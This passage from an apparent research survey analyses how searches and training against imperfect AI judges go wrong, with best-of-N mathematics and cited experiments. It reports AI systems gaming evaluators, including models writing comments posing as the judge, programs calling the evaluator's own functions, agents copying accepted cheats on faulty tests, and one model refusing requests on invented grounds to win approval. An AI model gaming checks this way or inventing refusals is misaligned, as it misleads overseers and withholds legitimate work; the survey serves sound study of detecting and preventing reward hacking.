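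People may also favour familiar images. Nine of Picbreeder's ten most common tags name recognisable things, such as faces, birds and ghosts, and the tenth is "Cool Pattern". This is weak evidence, because people tend to tag images with the names of things anyway. Popularity had a clearer effect, with users branching top-rated images about four times as often as the average image. Those images may have been better starting points, but the site also displayed them on its front page, so some of their lead probably came from exposure. Secretan and colleagues put a random selection on the same page so that users would see other images too.

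A convincing write-up can mislead even experts. CodeScientist's outside reviewers read only the papers the system had written, and a majority of them passed 13 of the 19 results. One of the researchers then read the code and logs, tried to replicate the results with more samples, and rejected seven of the 13. The reviewers' marks had barely differed between the two groups. On average, 94% of the reviewers had judged the six surviving results sound, compared with 90% for the seven rejected ones. One of the rejected papers reported that an agent did better when it built and checked a map of relationships between objects. In the code, the agent built the map but never used it, and chose its actions at random. Additional reviewers would probably have missed this too if they had read only the paper. Three other results disappeared when the researcher reran them with more samples.

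## What selection does to an imperfect score

Luck partly explains why CodeScientist flagged the three results that later disappeared, and the same problem affects any search with an imperfect score. A candidate usually comes first both because it is good and because the evaluator overrates it. The four views differ partly on how long a search can run before overrating matters more than quality.

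### Best-of-N with ordinary errors

Write a candidate's score as $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose that both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero, and that they are independent, so the evaluator is no more likely to overrate good candidates than bad ones. The quality of the best-of-N winner then follows in three steps:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance $\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2$.
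2. The highest of $N$ normal draws is on average $a_N$ standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is $a_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$. The value of $a_N$ is 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.
3. Quality's expected share of a score equals its share of the variance. With equal variances the share must be half, because quality and error enter the score in exactly the same way.

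Multiplying the winner's score by quality's share gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = a_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}} = a_N\, r\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. A perfect score would give $a_N\sigma_Q$, so $r$ is also the fraction of the possible gain that the search achieves.

If quality and error both have variance 1, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 3.55, of which 1.77 is quality and 1.77 is error. With 10,000 candidates, the average score is 5.45 and each part is 2.72. The extra candidates raise the winner's quality by 0.95, but they raise the error in its score by the same amount. With a perfect score, fewer than 200 candidates would have been enough to reach the same average quality.

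A better evaluator can improve results more than a much longer search. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates would have an average quality of 1.22, lower than with the original evaluator and 100 candidates.

In this model, more search never makes the result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same division between quality and error, and point out that such errors alone can't make quality fall as the score rises.

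### Rare, very large errors

A normal distribution has light tails, which means that extreme values are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this does to selection. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, then

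$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q+E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[Q].$$

When extreme errors are far more common than extreme quality, candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random. Their high scores come mostly from error, which is independent of quality.

Rare exploits can have a similar effect in a search of ordinary size. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger a flaw that adds an enormous amount to its score, and this amount varies so widely that quality has almost no influence on which of these candidates scores highest. Everything else is as in the normal model with equal variances.

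| Candidates | Winner's quality without exploits | Winner's quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Small searches rarely contain an exploit, so someone who tested this evaluator only on them would conclude that it worked well.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the errors are independent of quality and their tails shrink faster than any exponential, the expected quality of high scorers rises without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two *reward models*, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring text found no very large rewards. This suggests light-tailed errors, but only indirectly, because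 the researchers measured the rewards and not the errors.

Scores from code can behave differently. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task in which the best genuine programs scored about 0.01. Programs that found the evaluator's own functions and used them to test their answers typically scored above 0.015, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring programs would have kept only programs that exploited the evaluator.

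A judge that scores out of ten can make only bounded errors, which limits the damage in best-of-N. Suppose 1% of candidates get a 10 they deserve and another 0.1% get one by fooling the judge. With enough candidates, the winner is chosen at random from those with a 10, so one winner in eleven has fooled the judge, and drawing more candidates doesn't change that. But if no candidate deserves a 10, every winner with a 10 has fooled the judge.

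### A proxy that helps and then hurts

Independent errors in the score can at worst reduce the winner's quality to that of a random candidate. Selection can do worse than that only if the features that raise the score also lower the quality.

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as selection pressure grows. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and its score counted as true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of candidates grew, the gold score rose and then fell. The results fit the curve

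$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in the gold score and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results of the larger ones.

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows very slowly with $N$, the decline is slow too. If the gain peaked at 100 candidates, then under the formula it would reach zero only at about five million, far beyond the range tested.

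Gao and colleagues think the decline happens because selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving answers. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so selecting with them led to less decline. The gold model was a substitute for people, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than the exact position of its peak.

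Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much more data would help. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that each proxy achieved grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the task, so extending the search usefully beyond that limit requires more information about what people want.

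### How many judges is a panel worth?

Averaging several judges reduces error only where their mistakes differ. Suppose $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the panel's average error as $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

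is the effective number of judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further judges would bring the figure above 2. In the best-of-100 example, such a panel would raise the winner's quality from 1.77 to 2.01. Ten independent judges would raise it to 2.39.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test, on average. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. A search could exploit a bias like that even if all nine judges had to approve the result.

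Using a different kind of model as the judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like judges that return probabilities instead of text. The two kinds of judge were mostly wrong on the same cases, and the vendors' more capable models made the same errors.

Disagreement between judges is an incomplete guide to when to distrust them, because it measures only the part of the error that differs from judge to judge. Suppose every judge gives layout A a 9 and layout B a 7. A may be two points better, or the layouts may be equally good and every judge may overrate A by two, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect a shared error without further assumptions.

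Detecting an error shared by the whole panel requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. If a stronger model supplies that measure, its random mistakes look exactly like a shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact test and a human rater, would solve this.

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far a search can be misled. For $N$ candidates, the winner's expected overstatement satisfies

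$$\mathbb{E}[S-Q] \le b + \sqrt{2v\log N},$$

where $b$ is the panel's average bias on the task as a whole and $v$ describes the spread of its remaining error. The winner's expected quality is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log N}$ below that of the best candidate. The candidates' errors needn't be independent of each other. They must, however, have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and average zero over the candidates the search draws, once $b$ is removed.

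The slow growth is reassuring, but the bound is loose. For 100 candidates and ten judges with a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.55 and the bound allows a loss of quality of up to 4.5. The best candidate is 2.5 better than an average one, so the bound doesn't guarantee that selection beats a random choice. Afrin and Shihab tried a version with fewer assumptions about the tails on real data, and it was uninformative too. They estimate that a useful result would have needed about 100,000 pairs of test answers instead of 80.

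In an experiment on school mathematics problems, a panel of five judges did slightly better than single judges on average. The panel chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat a simple average.

### Agreement across tasks and within one task

Researchers often check a judge by comparing its scores with people's across many tasks at once. This can make the judge look much better at selection than it is. Some tasks get good answers from nearly every model, and others get poor answers from all of them. A judge that detects only this difference will agree well with people overall, but it can't pick the best of several answers to the same task, which is what a search needs it to do.

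Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 questions with four answers each. GPT-5's marks had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. Landesberg then tested five other judges on 500 questions:

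| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a question | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In the normal model, the share of the possible gain that selection achieves equals the correlation between score and quality. For every judge, the correlation within a question is within six percentage points of the share achieved, so the model works surprisingly well here. The overall correlation predicts the share much less well, although it correctly ranks Claude Sonnet 4 slightly above GPT-4.1-mini, which achieved a little less of the gain. The correlation within a question ranks Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lower.

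GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it used only about 20 different marks, so two answers to the same question tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%, which supports using tournaments. But the test included some very easy pairs. In a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than marking each answer separately once Landesberg accounted for the computation used.

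How accurate a judge seems also depends on the candidates used to test it. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at the difficult choices. An evolving search makes this problem worse over time because its candidates grow more alike. If the error stays the same size while the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.25, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.24. A judge that guided the early rounds well may therefore be of little use later.

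### When candidates inherit errors

Unlike best-of-N, an evolutionary search can pass scoring errors from parents to children. This happens when the judge overrates something in the candidate itself, such as confident wording, because the children tend to keep both the wording and the undeserved marks. If the judge's marks are just noisy, each child gets a new random error and only the quality carries over.

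Suppose each child differs from its parent in quality and in this inherited error by independent normal amounts, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 children adds about 0.35 to both quality and error. Ten rounds add about 3.5 to quality, so evolution can improve programs a lot even with a judge this poor.

Now suppose real improvements become harder to find, so the standard deviation for quality falls to 0.05, while changes that raise only the judge's score are as easy to make as before. Each round now adds 0.03 to the quality and 0.49 to the error. The score still rises by 0.52 per round, compared with 0.71 earlier, but 94% of the rise is error. The search is now very close to empty optimisation, although the judge has not changed.

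Afrin and Shihab's bound covers an evolving search only if each new candidate's error averages zero and has light tails, given the search's history. The children of an overrated parent break that condition. Splitting the search into many small rounds doesn't necessarily reduce the risk either. Akhbari (2026) points out in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that the total number of candidates evaluated matters, not the number in each round.

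Evolution can also lead the search to candidates unlike any the evaluator was built for. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with a model that predicts how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow. They trained it on variants close to the natural protein, then used it to guide a search among more distant ones. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

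Their remedy is to use the approximate evaluator only to choose which candidates get a real test. A candidate must pass that test to become a parent, so an overrated one wastes a test but has no descendants. On five design problems, this achieved on average 99% of the improvement of a search without the approximate evaluator, using 59% fewer real tests. Where no real test exists, a second evaluator can at least screen the parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent reads each program's code and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This helps only if the second agent catches flaws that the first evaluator misses.

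Some searches could avoid inheritance. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that drawing independent candidates can often match evolution while processing much less text. On tasks where it does, best-of-N would also prevent errors from passing from one candidate to the next.

### Telling helpful pressure from harmful

A search is doing harm when the score rises and an independent measure of quality falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this as the practical sign of over-optimisation. If the independent measure stays flat, the extra search is only wasted. A widening gap between score and quality doesn't prove that the search has gone wrong, because the gap widens even when every extra candidate helps.

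A team could check this on a real search as follows:

1. Before the search starts, choose an independent measure, such as an experiment or a group of experts, and keep its results out of the search.
2. Save the top-scoring candidates and a few random ones at several stages, for example after rounds 5, 15 and 40.
3. Mix the saved candidates and evaluate them without showing the experts the scores or the rounds.
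4. Compare the quality of the top scorers between rounds. Then check whether higher-scoring candidates are still better than lower-scoring ones within each round.

The comparison within rounds can give an early warning. If the correlation is close to zero by round 15, further selection is unlikely to help, even if quality hasn't fallen yet. The top scorers need the most attention because large errors are concentrated among them.

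Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, made this kind of comparison on a document-search system. The system gives each document a short code, and a language model learns to generate the codes of relevant documents. Training the full model to test one design took five hours, so a tiny model that took 20 minutes supplied the score. Across 21 designs for the codes, the two models' results had a rank correlation of 0.90, which would normally seem good enough to trust. The team then varied what the search was allowed to change:

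| What the search could change | Relevant documents found by the tiny model | Relevant documents found by the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting system) | 52.3% | 85.8% |
| The document codes | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| The training objective | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| The whole system | 62.9% | 76.1% |

Better codes helped both models, but a training objective that suited the tiny model didn't necessarily suit one about a thousand times larger. The team tested five designs from searches that could change the objective, and all five improved the score but made the full system worse. The correlation of 0.90 applied only to the kind of change the team had measured it on, so it needs to be checked again when a search starts making a new kind of change.

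The check also has to stay outside the search. According to Akhbari, AIRA₂, a system that automates machine-learning research, ensures this by dividing each task's data into three parts. The agents train on the first and the search uses the second to select candidates, while the third stays hidden from both until the run ends.

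## Experiments in which systems were optimised against a judge

Most of the cleanest experiments on judges use school mathematics problems. Every such problem has a known answer, which makes it easy to keep a measure of quality that the optimisation doesn't use. Most of these experiments optimise by training, which changes the model itself, whereas a search selects among the outputs of an unchanged model. Training can change a model's output much more than a short search can, so these experiments are better evidence about long searches than about short ones.

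### Small models trained to please a judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, a judge scored them, and GRPO made the better-scoring ones more likely. The judge, a separate model that stayed fixed, was given the problem and the solution but no answer key. It was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the score was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

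Wang regularly tested the models on 200 problems kept out of training. These are three of the results for the 0.5B model after 150 training steps:

| Judge | Answers approved by the judge | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |

The first row is an example of empty optimisation. In the other two, training made the model worse, and by the end the OLMo-2 judge approved practically every answer although almost none were correct. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution to a problem in which three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, although it gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

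The results look better if measured only on the solutions written during training, where the 0.5B model's accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.47 with the 7B judge. But when Wang examined four cases with such a rise, most of it came from the models becoming more consistent. Their random samples had moved closer to the answer they gave when always choosing the likeliest next word, and that answer had hardly improved.

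As a control, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). None of the five judges used with that model had produced an average gain above 4 points at any point in training. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points from correct answers, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the 7B judge may not be due to the judge. But it still scored 0.32 after 150 steps of this training, so the training method alone doesn't explain a drop to 0.02.

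### Judge accuracy, or the gap between judge and model?

Wang measured how deeply each judge was fooled by

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0},$$

where $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and $F$ is the share it accepted late in training. For the 0.5B model and the 7B judge, $F$ rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so $h$ was 0.37. For the OLMo-2 judge it was nearly 1.

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges also did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size was a poor predictor across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

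Another explanation is that the gap in ability between judge and model matters most. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. If the gap mattered most, a judge with a larger advantage over its model should take at least as long to be fooled as one with a smaller advantage. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and in both the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its model. That judge solved the problems about as well as the model did.

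The case of a clearly weaker judge therefore remains open. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge led to faster exploitation, but the change both lowered the judge's ability and widened the gap between it and the system being optimised.

Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered in one word, without reasoning first. The experiment used one task and one judge prompt, with two to four runs per pairing. It shows how badly such training can go, but not how often that would happen with today's much stronger judges.

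### Searches against a judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a best-of-N search with no training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them, while hidden tests measured whether they worked. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on the tests. When the search kept the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge with 8 billion parameters still overstated the pass rate by 38 points.

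Zhou's formula explains when this can happen. If $A$ is the true accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $M$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{approval} - \text{accuracy} = (1-A)F - AM \le 1 - A.$$

A judge can't overstate accuracy by much if nearly all the answers are right. The risk of overstatement is greatest on difficult tasks, where most candidates fail and where people most want to use search.

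Other searches have gone well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges with 20 and 30 billion parameters picked the best of several answers, and a separate 120-billion-parameter model graded their picks. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. The grader could share some of the judges' errors, since it comes from the same series as one of them. In the simulated-shop experiment with JET, a judge-guided search more than doubled a true score that the judge had no access to, so that objection doesn't apply there.

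The distance $d$ in Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough way to compare training with search. Its square is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Wahi cites a proof that best-of-N with 16 candidates can raise this divergence to at most 1.8. In Wang's runs with the 3B judge, the divergence for the 0.5B model was between 5.0 and 7.3 when $h$ reached 0.3. Best-of-N would need at least 400 to 4,000 candidates per problem to reach that divergence. With the 1.5B model and the 7B judge, it would need at least two million.

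Zhou's search failed after moving a much smaller distance because it didn't need to find unusual errors in the judge. The judge already accepted about 45% of wrong programs, so a set of 16 candidates was likely to include several wrong programs that it would accept. As Wahi points out, distance alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a method is.

### Pleasing vocabulary and polished papers

Wahi's searches on real products rewrote a system's instructions. In one, an agent checked documents for policy breaches, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The search found that the judge favoured certain terms and rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding breaches did not improve. Each test had fewer than 20 documents, so the percentages are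 rough, but a gain that large with no change in precision is hard to explain by chance.

A search can also improve the judge itself. Wahi tuned a judge to match people's ratings of code quality, and it agreed with them exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning. On the full set of 54, which includes those 15, it agreed on 51.9%, so agreement on the other 39 must have been about 41%. The 80% was therefore a poor predictor of agreement on other repositories, though some of the drop may come from errors in the ratings for those 39, which were supplied by a model calibrated against people.

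In *iterative self-refinement*, a system repeatedly revises one piece of work in response to a reviewer's comments. Zhou notes that Pan and colleagues found inflated scores in 2024 when one model both wrote and judged the work. More recent systems use separate reviewer agents. In *HLER* (2026), which automates economic research, the reviewer's average mark for 12 papers rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity gained 2.1 points and the credibility of the causal claims 1.4, but novelty gained only 0.3. Useful revision would produce this pattern, since adding tests and explaining the method can't make an old idea new. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a similar rise for 30 papers, from 5.37 to 6.53, but it used each paper's highest-scoring revision, so some of the rise is due to chance. In both cases the marks came from the reviewer whose comments had guided the revision, so they can't show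 how much the papers improved.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports a case in which a paper's score from an AI reviewer rose to 6 out of 10 after edits to its presentation that left the experiments and results unchanged. The reviewer first listed six weaknesses. After the edits, it dropped three and described the other three more mildly. It had criticised the use of only two datasets, but later praised them as complementary.

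### Which errors does optimisation find?

Knowing that a judge has flaws doesn't reveal which one a system will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a simple product predicts it well. If a model writes $n$ answers per training step, a share $p$ of them follow some worthless pattern and the judge accepts a share $F$ of those, then the pattern earns

$$n \times p \times F$$

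rewards per step. With 256 answers, $p = 2\%$ and $F = 60\%$, that is about three. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

A judge with higher overall accuracy can still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges on hard problems. The one with 97.9% accuracy on a standard test was exploited in all three runs, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain worthless answers that ordinary tests rarely contain.

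The researchers saw these effects only after planting the patterns in the model's earlier training. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers followed one of the patterns, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. At that rate, a search of 1,000 candidates would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such answer, while a search as long as FunSearch's would contain about a hundred.

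The direction of the evaluator's errors matters too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. A computer could work out which facts had decided the outcome, so the true score of every explanation was known. One evaluator was too generous because it ignored irrelevant facts that a model added to its explanation. Training on this evaluator's score brought that score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

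Some other faulty evaluators, including a language-model judge, did no harm because their errors mostly left the ranking of explanations unchanged. Arunkumar and colleagues could estimate the danger before training by measuring how often an evaluator ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The over-generous evaluator did so 21% of the time. It did some damage in every repeat run, but the amount varied too much to predict.

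### Do judges prefer their own work?

*Self-preference* is a judge's bias towards its own output. A model that prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may simply be right, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not separating such justified preferences from bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias when judges marked with rubrics, most strongly where a judge recognised the output as its own.

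However, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind judging. Their models made selections instead of writing text, which left little style to recognise. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. The results are consistent if judges respond partly to labels and partly to writing that resembles their own, in which case hiding names removes only the effect of labels.

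This matters most for a search when several models supply candidates. If one of them is also the judge, its candidates are more likely to become parents, and its style could come to dominate the population without being better. A judge from outside the group would remove that advantage, though it may still favour models from its own family.

### Does a flawed parent pass on its flaw?

If an earlier winner in the prompt got its score by exploiting the evaluator, the model may learn the exploit from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar case with teams of AI agents. Each programming problem included one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Before submitting, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, marked as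 accepted or rejected.

Among agents built on one OpenAI model, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own code, so a filter for duplicates wouldn't have caught them. In a later experiment, removing the "accepted" label reduced the number that cheated only slightly, from 81 to 74 out of 84. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the choice of earlier programs affects a search much more than showing their scores in the prompt does.

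An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Systems that put failed candidates in the prompt as lessons could spread exploits in the same way. Nobody has yet tested whether removing the rejected cheats would stop this.

In Vaid's experiment the flaw was in a test, not a judge, and the agents weren't running an evolutionary search. Still, copying may be even more likely in such a search, because the prompt asks the model to build on the parent. Copying also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, much like the rule for parents in *Janus*.

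### Stronger judges and held-out judges

Replacing the judge with a stronger one often reduces exploitation, as in Wang's comparisons within families, but it doesn't reliably remove it. In another of Zhou's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and then trained on those judgments. The researcher limited its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Approval rose from 72% to 94% without any gain in accuracy. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

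| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three judges, all required to accept | 44% | 55% |

Training against three judges from different families at once increased the share of wrong answers that all three accepted, from 41% to 73%. A held-out judge also accepted wrong answers more often.

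Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, then trained other models against the small judges on open-ended requests. When the small judges marked answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose while the large judge's scores fell, which exposed the failure. When the small judges reasoned first, the large judge's scores rose too. But one model had achieved this by refusing requests on invented grounds and defending the refusal, which became clear only from reading its answers. Those answers also beat Gemini-2.0-flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

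A held-out judge can therefore help detect when a system is exploiting the training judge, but failing to detect an exploit is only weak evidence that there is none. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another model family score the model's answers every 20 training steps and checks whether the gap between the two judges' scores widens. Neither a constant bias in either judge nor an exploit that fools both equally can widen that gap.

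### Changing how the judge works

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the candidate. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was instructed to recompute the solution. It could solve 93% of these problems, but before this change it had tended to accept the answer it was shown.

This works only if the judge can solve the task. In the programming search, it reduced the 8B judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but slightly increased the 1.7B judge's. The task must also have a single answer to compare. A looser version asks the judge for reasons before the mark. For Wahi's code-quality judge, this raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more matches among 54 repositories, after four rounds of rubric changes had not helped.

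Kenton and colleagues tested debate by training a model to solve mathematics problems while a copy of it criticised the solutions. A weaker judge read both sides and rewarded whichever it believed. Without the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model learned to write comments posing as the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%.

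The critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every debate by writing long criticisms. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the criticism helped compensate. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster exploitation than having it score one at a time, which is evidence against the assumption that tournaments are safer. All these tests used problems with correct answers, so it is still unclear whether debate would help with research ideas or design.

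A team that finds an exploit can also repair the judge. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs by blocking one pattern that the judge had been accepting. The model found another flaw in every run, and their formula predicted which flaw it would find in three of them. Repairing a judge can delay exploitation, but each new version needs testing for the flaws that remain.

### Stopping early and checking against people or tests

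Kenton and colleagues' model learned some mathematics from the judge before accuracy fell, so stopping at peak accuracy would have kept most of the benefit. But they point out that nobody can identify that peak without correct answers.

Even a modest set of problems with known answers can reveal a collapse in accuracy. Wang's accuracy figures, measured on 200 problems, had a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a fall from 33% to 2% was easy to detect. Detecting a change of two points would require a standard error of about one point, and therefore about 2,200 problems. Periodic checks are therefore much better for catching serious damage than for finding the best moment to stop optimising.

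Wahi's results were similar. In the largest test set, the search improved the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases it could use and by 10.5 points on 19 frozen cases withheld from it, which suggests the gain was real. Most of the smaller sets had only four to eight frozen cases, so one case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Re-running the tests after each change still caught six changes that made results worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

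Wahi also plants a case that no system can pass without cheating, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a test that accidentally required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of policy. The only agents that passed had found the answer key.

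## Research ideas: do the preferred ones turn out better?

Research ideas have no answer key, so the nearest equivalent is to carry out ideas that people have already rated and see whether the ratings predicted the results. A group at Stanford University did this in two studies of ideas for prompting language models.

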